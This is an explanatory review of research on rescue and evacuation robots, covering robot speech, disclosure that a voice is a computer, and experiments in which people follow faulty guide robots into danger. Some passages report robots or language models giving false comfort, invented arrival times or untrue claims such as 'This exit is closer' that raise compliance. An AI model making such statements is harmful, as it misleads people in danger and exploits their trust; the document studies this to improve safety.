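| Languages | Those the speaker or an interpreter knows | Those recorded in advance | Many, if it can make out the words |
| False statements | Mistakes and well-meant false comfort | True when recorded, perhaps not now | Can invent details, such as an arrival time |
| Comfort | Probably the most | Little after the first few plays | Can answer for hours without tiring |

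For evacuation, a recorded message is usually the best choice. A few words are enough, and a recording starts at once and still plays if the robot loses its connection. The main danger is that the message goes out of date, so the robot must be able to stop it or switch to another when an exit closes.

A language model that runs in the cloud can be too slow for urgent warnings, and the robot can't reach it at all where concrete blocks the signal. The robot that Oza and colleagues built took about 12 seconds on average to issue a warning, of which around 9.5 were spent communicating with remote AI models. A person walking normally covers about 15 metres in that time. If the delay passes 20 seconds, the robot uses a pre-written alert, a sensible fallback for any robot that relies on a network. The researchers used a 2023 version of GPT-4, and newer models may well answer faster. A faster model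 they tried took about 5 seconds but was worse at telling a toy gun from a real one.

A few seconds matter much less in a long entrapment, where the harder question is whether a language model can talk well to someone in distress. *DispatchMAS* (2025) tested an AI dispatcher in 100 simulated medical emergencies. Its messages scored 80.9 on the Flesch scale of reading ease, roughly the level of an American 12-year-old, and 90 per cent were rated polite or somewhat polite and none impolite. These results are encouraging for the wording, but the calls were simulated, and the researchers estimated response times from the number of utterances instead of measuring how long the computer took. Someone who is bleeding can still find an easy sentence hard to follow, and a polite message can still give wrong advice.

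For *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had people work on a detective puzzle in late 2025 with a robot in the same room. An AI system controlled the robot, with no hidden operator. One version of the robot only answered questions and made brief check-ins. The other looked for signs of frustration or hesitation and offered encouragement and help. Participants trusted the responsive version more, but they did no better on the puzzle with it. This difference in trust shrank when the robot and the person had trouble understanding each other.

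This was a small pilot in a quiet room, and people weren't assigned to versions fully at random, but both findings matter for rescue. Rubble sites are noisy and an injured person may mumble, so a rescue robot is likely to face the conditions that weakened the benefit. And if warm speech raises trust without improving the help, it can lead people to rely on a robot more than they should.

During an entrapment, a person should therefore do the talking whenever one is available, especially for medical advice and bad news. A language model could interpret between a survivor and a rescuer who share no language, or keep a survivor company while the rescuer deals with someone else. It should call the rescuer back if the survivor gets worse or asks something it can't answer. It shouldn't say when help will arrive unless the rescue team has just told it. Nass wanted a robot companion to be optimistic,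 but not overly so, and a model that tries to comfort people could easily be too optimistic. If the connection fails, the robot can at least play a stored recording that explains why nobody is talking.

### Telling people who is speaking

A trapped person should know whether they are hearing a rescuer, a recording or a language model, because it affects what they can conclude from the words. If a firefighter says "we're right above you", somebody is there. The same sentence from a language model is only as reliable as the information the model has received. A survivor who finds out after three hours that the kind voice was a computer may also doubt everything else it told them, and they have nobody else to ask.

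The main objection is that the truth might frighten people or leave them feeling abandoned. Groom and colleagues found that the robot that openly called itself a robot caused the least fear, but left people feeling more alone than the one that claimed to be a human controller. Loneliness is therefore the more serious worry. The best answer is to connect the survivor to a real person regularly, and to tell them when that will happen.

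It isn't safe to assume that people will work out who is talking. When four schoolgirls tested Survivor Buddy on their friends for a television programme, most of the friends looked at the robot's head while it "spoke", although the sound came from loudspeakers almost 90 degrees away. This demonstration lacked proper controls, but it suggests that people may attribute any voice to the machine in front of them.

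During an evacuation there is no time for introductions, and a clear marking on the robot is enough. Someone following an arrow needs to know that the exit is open far more than who chose it. A robot can introduce itself to a trapped person in a few seconds: "I'm a computer. Ana, a firefighter, can hear us both and will talk to you soon." It should say this only if Ana exists and is listening, and Ana should give her own name when she takes over.

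## Do people follow a robot out of danger?

In staged emergencies, most people follow a robot to an exit if nothing they can see contradicts it. Far fewer follow if a crowd is running the other way or the robot has just taken them on a pointless detour. Published figures, all from staged emergencies, range from about 2 per cent to more than 95 per cent.

### How researchers stage an escape

Real emergencies are too rare and unpredictable for experiments with robot guides, as Nayyar and Wagner (2023) point out in *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*. Researchers usually stage an emergency instead. A volunteer meets a robot, which normally leads them to a room, and begins an unrelated task, such as reading an article. Then an alarm sounds and the robot offers to lead the volunteer to an exit. The researchers record which way the volunteer goes and ask about it afterwards.

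The task distracts volunteers from what the researchers are planning. The walk to the room gives them some experience of the robot, and researchers can make that experience worse by sending the robot the wrong way.

In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research*, Wagner treats the percentage of people who follow the robot as a measure of both trust and usefulness. Strictly, it measures compliance, since people may follow the robot only because they see nothing else to follow.

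Robots can guide people by shepherding or by hand-offs. In shepherding, one robot leads a person or group all the way to an exit. In hand-offs, several robots stand where people have to choose a direction, such as corridor junctions. Each robot points to the next, and the last one points to the exit.

A shepherding robot stays close to the people it guides, so it can slow down for someone who is limping, detect a medical problem and explain a change of route. But it has to move quickly, steer around obstacles and detect whether anyone is still following. In 2021 Wagner knew of no shepherding robot developed for use outside simulations.

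Hand-off robots only have to reach their posts, so they can be slow and don't need to climb stairs. If one breaks down, people may still notice another. They suit open places such as stadiums better than hotels with short, winding corridors, where people may lose sight of one robot before they can see the next. Smoke causes the same problem.

Wagner suggests combining the methods. Robots would point the way while most people leave, then search the building and lead out anyone who is hiding or too frightened to move without an escort. This is still a proposal, but the people left at the end are likely to include many of those who most need help.

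### A robot against a crowd

In 2019 Nayyar and Wagner compared shepherding and hand-offs in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*. They paid 480 people in the United States $3 each to take part in an online simulation. A silent, two-armed robot led each player through a virtual office to a meeting room, either directly or by an obvious detour. A message then announced an emergency, and players had 40 seconds to find an exit.

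The robot always directed players to the right. In the shepherding version, it waited at the door and stopped or came closer if the player didn't follow. In the hand-off version, three identical robots stood along the route. Half the players also saw a crowd of virtual people run to the left. Both exits were out of sight and equally far away.

| Share who followed the robot | Shepherding | Hand-offs |
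|---|---|---|
| No crowd, no earlier mistake | 75% | 27% |
| No crowd, earlier mistake | 60% | 19% |
| Crowd, no earlier mistake | 45% | 2% |
| Crowd and earlier mistake | 12% | 3% |

Each figure comes from about 60 people, so 2 and 3 per cent represent one person and two people.

The crowd had a larger effect than the robot's mistake. When the crowd went a different way from the hand-off robots, 87 per cent of players followed the crowd if the robot had made no mistake, and 90 per cent if it had. They may have done so without thinking badly of the robots, since several people running the same way is reasonable evidence of a way out when you can't see either exit.

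The mistake also did more harm when people could follow a crowd instead. It lowered the share who followed the shepherding robot by 15 percentage points without a crowd and by 33 with one. The experiment with different robot messages suggested that giving people a short reason to follow the robot may undo some of this harm.

The 2019 experiment had no version without a robot, so it can't show how many players would have turned right anyway. It could be quite a few, since the two hidden exits were the same distance away. The 75 per cent figure therefore probably overstates the robot's influence, and the hand-off robots may have had very little. Some players may have misunderstood the hand-off robots rather than distrusted them, because players had to work out from a silent gesture that they should walk towards another robot at the far end of a corridor.

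### A smoke alarm in a real building

An experiment in a building produced much higher figures. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm without warning during a robot experiment with 112 people. They tested both shepherding and hand-offs, with some people alone and others in groups. Overall, 95.28 per cent followed the robots' guidance to a distant exit that was less familiar than the way they had come in.

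*Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) gives more detail on the volunteers who were alone with one shepherding robot. They received $50 and knew they would meet a robot, but not that there would be an emergency. An operator drove the robot remotely. It led each volunteer to a room and used its arms to direct them to a cubicle, where they read a paper. After four minutes an experimenter triggered the alarm, and the robot turned towards the door and gestured at it. Signs marked both exits.

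The reported 95.28 per cent matches 101 people out of 106 but no whole number of people out of 112, so the researchers probably left a few people out of the calculation. There were even fewer independent decisions, because people in a group can follow one another.

Two of the 14 volunteers who were alone with the shepherding robot didn't follow it. That is a large share of the refusals if only five people in the whole study refused, but a group of 14 is too small to show that this version worked worse than the others.

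The success of hand-offs in the building is more surprising, because only about a quarter of players in the virtual office followed hand-off robots, even with no crowd and no earlier mistake. In the building, so few people overall refused to follow that most of those who met hand-off robots must have followed them.

Hand-offs were also faster in the building. People waited about as long before setting off in each condition, but those with several robots got out sooner, perhaps because they could walk at their own pace instead of following a robot. Wagner had cited the 2019 experiment as showing that shepherding reduced evacuation time more, but the results in that paper cover where people went and don't include how long they took. A building manager who can afford only simple robots has less reason to rule out hand-offs than the virtual results suggested.

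### Why the figures are so far apart

In another experiment with a physical robot, *Robot Guided Crowd Evacuation*, Boukas, Kostavelis and colleagues (2015) used a computer model of crowd behaviour to help the robot approach groups of people and redirect them to a less congested exit. According to Wagner, about 12 per cent of evacuees followed its guidance, which is much closer to the low end of the range.

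That robot's job was to divert part of a crowd, so 12 per cent doesn't mean it failed. If everyone had followed it, they would have crowded the other exit. Boukas and colleagues report that the robot significantly improved the evacuation in its crucial early period. *Interactive and collaborative robot-assisted emergency evacuations*, a slide presentation by Wagner, Zhu and Lin, cites the 2003 Station nightclub fire, which killed 100 people, as an example of high casualties at choke points. Diverting even one person in eight could help in such a place. The 12 per cent may also be a share of a crowd that included people who never came near the robot, whereas everyone in the building experiment had a robot to guide them.

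Testing people on a screen rather than in a building may make less difference than it seems to, at least for shepherding. The fairest comparison is between people who were alone, saw no crowd and had a robot that made no mistakes. Of these, 75 per cent followed the robot on a screen and 12 out of 14 (86 per cent) followed it in the building. With so few people in the building, that gap could easily be due to chance.

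Hand-offs are harder to explain. The first robot in the virtual office stood outside the meeting room and pointed down a corridor while a clock counted down from 40 seconds. In the building, the first robot stood where the volunteer's guide had stopped, so it was harder to miss. Volunteers there also had no countdown, so they had more time to work out what the robot meant.

The crowd is probably the most important difference. In the main building conditions, nobody ran the other way, although the researchers planned a variation in which actors would ignore the robot. The virtual crowd immediately started running at a fixed speed towards an exit nobody could see. Nayyar and Wagner acknowledged in 2023 that this behaviour was unlikely, because most emergencies begin with confusion and people looking for information.

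A real crowd might therefore compete less with a robot in the first minute, while people are still asking each other what is happening, and more once a group of colleagues or relatives has agreed on an exit. Neither experiment tested this. Zhou and colleagues' 2026 hotel game doesn't settle it either, because they deliberately left out crowds to study how one person reacts to robots in a corridor.

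The volunteers in the building also had few reasons to refuse. They had arrived only minutes earlier, so they had no desk full of belongings and no regular route out, and those who were alone had no friends to look for. The same people might have headed for their usual stairs after a false alarm in their own office.

It is also unclear how many of the participants believed the alarm. Believing it gave them a reason to leave quickly, but even those who suspected a test had a reason to follow the robot, because they had agreed to take part in a robot experiment for $50 and the robot was beckoning. Many of the 95 per cent could have followed out of politeness, so it would be rash to expect the same figure in a real fire.

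### Making a false alarm believable

Wagner argues that people show the fight-or-flight response, which strongly affects decisions, only if they believe they may be in danger. But a frightened volunteer could run into something or fall down the stairs, and the ethics board that has to approve the experiment will reasonably object to putting people at real risk. Researchers have tried to make volunteers feel in danger without that risk, for example by filling a corridor with artificial smoke until it set off the alarm, as the Georgia Tech Research Institute describes.

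Safety rules also limit who takes part. Volunteers in the building experiment had to be adults who could climb stairs, and the 14 who were alone with the shepherding robot had an average age of 28.5. The requirement is sensible, but it excludes children and many disabled people, who may need a guide most.

At universities, students also talk to each other, and once word spreads that the alarm is false, later volunteers will expect it. Wagner advises researchers to finish within a few days and nights if they can. The building experiment also excluded close acquaintances of the experimenters and people who had taken part in the team's earlier studies.

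Using the same volunteers repeatedly creates a similar difficulty. In an early virtual study, *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, Robinette and Howard had 15 male students escape from a shopping centre seven times, six of them with a robot. Each followed the robot at least twice, and five followed it every time. But most tended to follow it at first and later leave by the exit they thought was closest. Six said they had followed it only until they understood the layout. The results are therefore more informative about regular visitors to a building than about people who face a single fire without practice.

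Hu, Ryu and colleagues (2023), in *Nudging or Waiting?*, found that repetition can change which robot works best. They had 20 university participants escape twice from a virtual school with a three-minute limit, and paid them to collect objects on the way. The bonus was 5 cents times the square of the number of objects, so each object added more than the one before. Anyone who ran out of time lost the bonus. One robot kept moving towards the exit and came back only if the person was out of sight, while the other stayed close until the person chose to leave.

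In the first round, the robot that kept moving was more effective than the one that waited. By the second round there was no clear difference, and people liked the waiting robot as much or slightly more. Designers should give more weight to the first round, because most people in a real evacuation will never have followed a robot before.

The payments also give people a reason to stay, while other experiments give them little. Many survivors of the 2001 World Trade Center attack delayed leaving to collect their belongings. A few dollars in a game is a weak stand-in for a laptop or a pet, but using it is better than assuming everyone wants to leave immediately.

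Questionnaires can't fill all these gaps because, according to Wagner, what people say they did often conflicts with recordings of how they moved. Two of Robinette and Howard's volunteers described differences in how their two robots behaved, although both robots had the same programming. One of these volunteers thought that one of the robots was trying to deceive him.

Recording a person's whole route is also better than noting only the exit they chose, because people may start to follow a robot and then change their minds. Nayyar and colleagues used their recordings of the building experiment to train a model that predicts where a person will be a quarter of a second later. Its average error was about 10 centimetres in the same building but 6.7 metres in an online evacuation game. The game was a hard test because it had a different scale and recorded positions only once a second. Still,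 a robot that uses such a model to check whether someone is following would need new data for each kind of building.

Virtual reality may offer a compromise between running experiments in a laptop game and in a smoke-filled corridor. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022) describes an experiment in which volunteers talk to a physical robot and then explore a calm virtual building, so that they don't expect an emergency. A fire then breaks out, and the robot leads them through smoke as virtual bystanders collapse.

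Virtual reality headsets can affect people's decisions as well as make a scene more vivid. Zhang, Paes and colleagues (2025) found in *Comparative analysis of fire evacuation decision-making in immersive vs. non-immersive virtual reality* that people who felt more negative emotion and saw more risk tended to make worse choices, particularly in immersive virtual reality. The choices of calm players at a desk may therefore poorly predict whether a frightened person will follow a robot or a crowd.

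Staged experiments won't necessarily rank designs correctly, though researchers often hope they will even if the percentages are wrong. Hand-offs, for example, did very badly on a screen and well in a building. Wagner says that attempts to confirm simulation results with physical experiments have had mixed success. A useful next test would be to put robots into the unannounced fire drills that offices already hold. Most people would suspect a drill, but they would be among colleagues, with their coats on their chairs and a usual way out.

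## Why do people follow a robot that is wrong, and what stops them?

People who follow a faulty robot probably assume that it has more information about the emergency than they do. More people than engineers expected still follow a robot after seeing it make mistakes before the emergency. In experiments, people most reliably stopped following the robot when it switched itself off. Some also stopped when it made an obvious mistake during the emergency.

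Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, trace overtrust to two errors: underestimating the harm that could come from following a robot, and underestimating the chance that its advice is wrong. A person who follows a robot into a dead end may have made neither error. If they saw smoke in one direction and the robot pointed in the other, following it may have been a sensible choice given what they knew.

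### Smoke in the corridor

The best-known evidence of overtrust comes from Paul Robinette and colleagues at Georgia Tech. They recruited 42 volunteers, mostly college students, without telling them the real purpose of the research, according to Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016). Each volunteer followed a brightly coloured robot, labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" and controlled by a hidden researcher, to a conference room. The robot guided some volunteers well, but with others it entered the wrong room and drove round in a circle twice.

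The volunteer then filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed, while the researchers filled the corridor outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, the robot was in the smoke, lit up in red and pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer had come in by a different door, which had exit signs.

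*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) reports that all 26 people in the main experiment followed the robot, although half of them had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier. Robinette said the team had expected that half to ignore it.

This result supports only limited conclusions. The robot was pointing to a real exit, and the smoke was in the corridor volunteers had come in through, so going the other way was reasonable. The number of volunteers was also small. Even if one in five people would refuse to follow a robot they had just seen fail, there would be about a 5 per cent chance that nobody in a group of 13 refused.

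The researchers also ran smaller follow-ups with worse robots. In one, the robot pointed to a dark room with a sofa partly blocking the doorway. Gizmodo reports that two of the six participants squeezed past the sofa and went in, two stood beside the robot until the researchers fetched them, and two left by the emergency exit. The two who waited had not obeyed the robot, but they too might have died in a real fire. All six said afterwards that they wouldn't trust the robot again.

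In another follow-up, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. People still followed it once the alarm sounded. At most ten people can have taken part in this version, since the main experiment and the dark room follow-up account for 32 of the 42 volunteers.

The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* quotes the researchers as saying that the only way they found to convince people not to follow the robot was to have it make errors during the emergency. Even that did not work reliably in the dark room.

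### Fire and gunfire in virtual reality

A much larger study, in the news in December 2026, tested about 300 students. Nearly three in five followed a robot towards deadly danger after it had lost its way and admitted its mistakes, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026). Researchers led by the University of California, Merced (UC Merced) ran the study and published it in *Computers in Human Behavior*. A Korean news report, *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (홍, 2026), gives most of the results.

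Holbrook and colleagues had described the method in 2023. As in the team's 2022 virtual-reality experiment, participants meet a physical robot and tour a calm virtual building with it before the crisis. The tour starts in a virtual copy of the laboratory, which in the new study included the red stapler on the desk. Participants walk through the virtual world by sliding their feet, using attachments on their shoes.

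In the calm building, the robot tells participants they can go anywhere, gives them two minutes to explore and asks them to lead it out through any exit. The researchers included this stage so that nobody would later follow the robot just because they thought the software required it.

In the second building, the robot led a tour and went the wrong way twice before a fire or a shooting began. During the fire, a device around the participant's neck gave off a smell of smoke and a heater produced warmth. During the shooting, participants heard screams and breaking glass. In the 2023 version of the shooting, they also saw a bystander killed and others escaping through nearby exits, and there was a large whiteboard they could hide behind. The robot gave a series of bad recommendations and finally tried to lead participants to a distant exit near the gunman.

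| What the robot did | Result |
|---|---|
| Humanoid robot asked people to follow | 69% followed it towards danger |
| Non-humanoid robot asked people to follow | 49% followed it towards danger |
| Robot switched itself off | 100% escaped or hid |

The overall figure for the two robots that asked people to follow was 59 per cent, halfway between 69 and 49, which suggests that the groups were about the same size. If each had around 100 people, the 20-point gap has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it is probably real but could be much smaller or larger.

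In most earlier experiments, people obeyed humanlike robots no more than other robots, but those experiments mostly involved dull tasks or small favours. A humanlike body may have more influence on people who are frightened. However, the robots in this study probably differed in other ways too. *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* describes the same team's plan to compare RoboThespian, an adult-sized humanoid, with a pair of arms on a small wheeled base. If the final study used those two robots, size could explain some of the gap.

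This study is more informative than the one at Georgia Tech because it included a group whose robot switched itself off. Everyone in that group found safety without help, so people in the other groups could presumably have done so too. Their escape also shows that they didn't treat the crisis as a joke. But no group had a human guide who got lost twice and then asked people to follow. In an earlier experiment on a boring task, people obeyed a human coach for much longer than a robot, so such a guide might have led even more people into the fire.

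### Testing the explanations

The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that the robot had become an authority figure whom people were more likely to trust under time pressure. According to The Christian Science Monitor, they also suggested that the volunteers may have known they weren't in danger, been trying to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to finish the experiment. Another possibility they raised was that young students trust technology more than other people do.

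Time pressure can't be enough by itself to make people follow a robot, because people in a great hurry could still reject one that had made an earlier mistake. In *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2016) had online volunteers follow a robot through a virtual office, then gave them 30 seconds to escape a fire, with a countdown on the screen. In the emergency, 71 per cent of those whose robot had led them directly to a meeting room followed it, compared with 24 per cent of those whose robot had taken a roundabout route. No experiment reviewed here gave some people more time than others, which would be a direct test of time pressure.

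The idea that volunteers follow because they feel safe has more support. In *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017), people found their way through a virtual maze and chose whether to use a guide robot. *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (Wagner, 2018) compares two ways of motivating people in mazes like this. Some could earn a $1 bonus for getting out quickly, on top of about $2 in pay, while others read that they would survive only if they found the exit in time.

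After the robot failed once, decisions to follow it fell by 30 per cent among people playing for the bonus and by 50 per cent among those playing for survival. The survival group was also 15.1 per cent less likely to follow at the start. If an imaginary death makes people more careful than a small sum of money does, people who think a smoke alarm is fake may follow a robot more readily than they would in a real fire. That is a serious objection to applying the Georgia Tech result to real emergencies. But no one was in danger in either version of the maze, so the experiment did not measure how real fear affects the decision to follow a robot.

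The UC Merced participants also knew they were in a simulation, and were told before they agreed to take part that it could include life-threatening emergencies. Knowing they couldn't be hurt may have made them more willing to go along with the robot, but it didn't stop anyone in the third group from escaping or hiding.

### When following makes sense

Some people follow a robot they distrust because they have no better option. Participants in the bonus version of the maze often said they had lost trust in the robot, but they kept using it. Their comments suggested that they considered it better than no guidance.

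Wagner's theory of trust gives a way to make this precise. It applies when trusting a partner who comes through is better than not trusting, and not trusting is better than trusting a partner who lets you down. Let G, N and B be a person's chances of survival in those three cases, from best to worst, and let p be the chance that the robot is right. Someone who follows the robot survives with probability pG + (1 − p)B, so following is the better choice when:

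p > (N − B) / (G − B)

Suppose a person who follows the robot has a 90 per cent chance of surviving if it is right and a 30 per cent chance if it is wrong, while going back through the smoke gives them a 60 per cent chance. Following is better if the robot is right more than half the time. If they can instead see a clear exit that gives them an 85 per cent chance, following is better only if the robot is right more than about 92 per cent of the time.

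This may explain much of the difference between the smoky corridor and the online office. The Georgia Tech volunteers would have had to walk through smoke to leave the way they came in. The online players could see a sign to another exit nearby, and 126 of the 149 who didn't follow the robot went there. It doesn't explain what happened at UC Merced, where people passed safe exits and hiding places on the way to the fire.

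### Does the robot seem to know more, or to be in charge?

Alan Wagner, who worked on both the Georgia Tech and UC Merced research, said after the smoke experiment that people seem to believe robots know more about the world than they do. Someone who overestimates a robot in this way may follow it even when they can see an exit, because they assume the robot knows the exit is unsafe.

Another explanation is that people obey because the robot seems to be in charge. In *People Trust Robots, Even When They Don't Inspire Trust*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2016) wondered where a robot ranks among authority figures, for instance compared with a man in a hazmat suit. One of his readers suggested that the robot's authority came from the person who told the volunteers to follow it. Another pointed out that an "Emergency Guide Robot" isn't meant for finding conference rooms, so failing at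 that is little evidence of how it will perform in a fire. This is a good objection to calling the volunteers gullible, but it applies less well to the UC Merced robot, which was supposed to be a tour guide and got lost while giving a tour.

Two pieces of evidence suggest that people follow a robot more because they think it is knowledgeable than because they think it has authority. In the online office experiment that compared robot messages, more people followed a robot that claimed to know the closest exit than one that called itself an emergency robot. People also defer to robots that only give advice. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, asked people to judge whether uncertain images showed enemy fighters or civilians, then had a robot agree or disagree. According to UC Merced's announcement of the study, about two-thirds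 changed their minds when the robot disagreed, although they had heard that its advice could be wrong. The advice was random. People deferred as much to a robot on a screen as to one in the room, so physical presence doesn't seem necessary.

The UC Merced researchers also attribute what happened in the fire and the shooting to stress. As 홍 summarises it, extreme stress narrows what people notice and consider and makes them want to rely on others, so someone who sees the robot as a well-meaning companion will stay with it when they should leave. This fits the higher figure for the humanoid, and the finding that people who already liked robots were more likely to follow. But people who like robots may also think robots are more competent, so that finding doesn't show whether they followed for companionship or because they believed the robot knew what to do. Measurements of pupil size, grip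 strength and gaze, which the team had designed its system to record, would be a better test of whether stress was responsible.

In UC Merced's *How I AI*, Holbrook also mentions people feeling that they are no longer responsible because the robot is "in charge". Authority is a plausible reason for following a robot that is wrong, but it is largely untested. An experimenter could test it by having a person tell some volunteers to follow the robot and letting others decide for themselves.

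### A robot that pays attention

People can also come to trust a robot's judgement because it acts attentively towards them. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Trust in HRI*, had 80 students in Israel each search an outdoor area with a robot dog. They were looking for cubes that would help them decipher a code. A hidden researcher controlled the dog. With half of the students it searched well, and with the other half it found only one useful cube. In each half, the dog was attentive to some students and not to others. The attentive dog stayed close while the student searched, did a "happy dance" when they found a useful cube, and shook and lowered its head when they found a useless one. The other dog waited in place and didn't react.

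Each student then answered nine pattern puzzles. For each one, the dog first walked to the answer it recommended. It was right on the first three and wrong on five of the other six. The researchers counted how often students chose the dog's wrong answers.

When the robot dog had searched badly, students copied its wrong answers more often if it had been attentive (p = 0.05). Those with an attentive dog copied it about as often as students whose dog had searched well. The pattern was clearer in the questionnaires. In interviews, 68 per cent of students with the attentive but incompetent dog expressed high trust in its abilities, compared with 30 per cent of those whose dog was neither attentive nor competent. Some said it made mistakes just as they did.

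Manor and colleagues conclude that attentiveness can make up for incompetence, but their attentive dog was also partly competent. Each time it danced at a right cube or shook its head at a wrong one, it showed that it could tell which symbols mattered, even if it was bad at finding the cubes. Students may have trusted it partly for that reason. A dog that only followed them around would have been a better test of attentiveness alone. The study also had only about 20 students in each group, and nothing bad happened to anyone who got a puzzle wrong.

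The result seems to conflict with the experiment by Ayaz and colleagues, in which the humanoid robot Pepper lost much of its influence when it made errors, even when it was expressive. The kind of error may explain the difference. Pepper's errors, such as interrupting, were lapses in attention, whereas the dog stayed attentive but failed at its task. If so, a trapped person might forgive a friendly robot for giving a wrong direction, which could kill them, but not for talking over them.

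### Telling people to stop

After the smoke experiment, the Georgia Tech team recommended clear signals to warn people when a robot can't be relied on, according to Mic's *This Robot Led People to Their Doom*. Gizmodo describes a stronger version, in which a malfunctioning robot orders people to stop following it.

The UC Merced experiments with a robot that switched itself off come closest to a test. In the 2023 version, the robot said there was an emergency and that it would power down, then went still. Everyone whose robot switched off got to safety or hid. This is encouraging, but the robot stopped before it had led anyone anywhere. People may find it harder to manage without the robot if it has already taken them halfway down an unfamiliar corridor.

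The fault signal also has to last. At Georgia Tech, an experimenter told people that the robot had broken down, and they still followed it when it reappeared with its lights on and its arms pointing. They could reasonably have thought that somebody had fixed it. A lost robot should therefore turn off the lights and lower the arms that make it look like a guide, and stay that way until a person has checked it. It could say "Don't follow me. Use the exit signs" before it goes silent, though nobody has tested those words.

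A bigger problem is that the robot may not detect its own error. A robot with a dead motor can register the fault, but one with an out-of-date map can direct people to a locked door without any warning. Switching off helps only with faults the robot can detect. To prevent map errors from misleading people, the robot needs some way to check that the building matches its map, or a person watching who can stop it.

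### Saying how sure it is

A robot could also say how confident it is in each direction it gives. None of these experiments tested this, but some show that a general warning is not enough. Manor and colleagues told every student that the dog was still in training and might make mistakes, and Holbrook and colleagues told people that the robot's advice could be wrong. Many people in both studies still relied on bad advice.

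General warnings that a robot is sometimes wrong probably fail because they don't help people tell whether it is wrong now. A statement about the present situation, such as "I can't see past this smoke", would be more useful, and easier to act on in a hurry than a percentage. The robot should say this only when it is true, because people would stop following a robot that always sounds unsure, even when it is guiding them correctly.

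### Apologies, promises and reasons

A robot can regain people's trust by apologizing after a mistake, but the timing of the apology seems to matter. In the online office, Robinette and colleagues had the robot take a roundabout route and then try to repair trust with a message in a speech bubble. Some people saw the message as soon as they reached the meeting room, while others saw it during the emergency, just as they had to decide whether to follow the robot.

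| Message | On reaching the room | During the emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Apology for taking so long | No clear effect | More people followed |
| Promise to be a better guide | No clear effect | More people followed |
| "This exit is closer" | Not tested | More people followed |

When the robot gave any of the three messages during the emergency, about the same share of people followed it as followed a robot that had made no mistake. An empty speech bubble had no clear effect, so the words mattered, not just the extra attention. Robinette and colleagues suggest that a promise about "next time" may have little effect because there may never be a next time, while a promise about "this time" is definite.

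The evidence that timing matters is stronger for promises than for apologies. The late promise worked significantly better than the early one (p = 0.003), but the difference between the late and early apologies could be due to chance (p = 0.089). The researchers also excluded the 29 per cent of participants who couldn't correctly identify what the robot had said. That makes sense for testing whether a message works on people who take it in, but many people in a noisy corridor won't, so the real effect would be smaller.

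These messages also make people follow a robot whether or not it has improved. "This exit is closer" was not really true, and neither was the similar message in the 2020 office experiment. A robot whose navigation is still broken could use the same words to lead people the wrong way again. Designers should let a robot promise better guidance only if something has changed, such as the robot finding its position again or an operator taking over. Even then, the robot should wait to make the promise until people have to choose.

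### Practice and exit signs

Training could help people to stop following a robot that is wrong, but a little practice probably isn't enough. The UC Merced participants had explored a building on their own, been told they could use any exit and led the robot out themselves, yet most of them followed it a few minutes later. They had practised in calm conditions, with a robot that hadn't yet got lost. A better drill might have the robot lead people towards a blocked exit during an alarm, so that they practise turning back. People who repeatedly escaped from a virtual shopping centre tended to stop following the robot once they had learned the layout. That is a good reason to teach staff where the exits are, although visitors won't have had either kind of practice.

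Exit signs help people who have already decided not to follow the robot. In the online office, most of the doubters followed the signs straight to an exit. But most of the UC Merced participants followed the robot past safe, marked exits, perhaps because they assumed it had a reason for passing them. A robot that has to lead people past a marked exit should say why in a few words that they can check, such as "Smoke behind that door". If it has no reason to give, its operator should suspect that something is wrong.

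Holbrook recommends that designers avoid making robots too humanlike in some situations, because the faces, voices and gestures that help people connect with a robot may also make them follow it into danger. The 20-point gap between the two robots supports this advice when the robot is wrong, but when it is right, the gap could mean that fewer people would follow a plainer robot out of the fire. How humanlike the robot should be therefore depends on how often it is right compared with the people it guides, which a building owner would have to measure before buying one.

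## What happens when people misread what a robot is there to do?

People who mistake a rescue robot for a weapon may hide from it, run away or attack it, and those who make the opposite mistake may walk up to a weapon. Someone who knows what a robot is for can still misjudge where it is about to go, and collide with it or take a wrong turn. People can make all of these mistakes even if they have a realistic idea of how competent the robot is.

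Better signals can prevent many mistakes about a robot's movements. Mistakes about its purpose are harder to prevent, at least in a war, because teaching people to come out for a friendly robot also makes it easier to lure them out with a hostile one.

### Children who hide from firefighters

Firefighters often frighten the people they come to save. Full gear hides their faces, their masks make their breathing loud, and they may arrive crawling. KFSK (2022), an Alaskan radio station, reported that when a firefighter crawled towards a kindergarten class during a safety visit, the children shrieked and scooted away. Some were playing, but others looked afraid, even though they were in their own classroom and a firefighter was there to explain the breathing apparatus.

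In a real fire, children may do the same. A firefighter told the Stettler Independent, a Canadian newspaper, that frightened children "run away from us instead of to us". *Firefighters Are Friends*, a safety page from the hospital company AdventHealth, says children aged four and under are at the highest risk of dying in a fire, partly because they hide from both the fire and the firefighters. It is unclear how many of those deaths involve hiding from firefighters rather than from the fire.

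Lost people sometimes avoid searchers too. In 2005 Brennan Hawkins, an 11-year-old Boy Scout, spent four days lost in the mountains of Utah. His parents said he had kept out of searchers' sight because he was afraid a stranger would take him.

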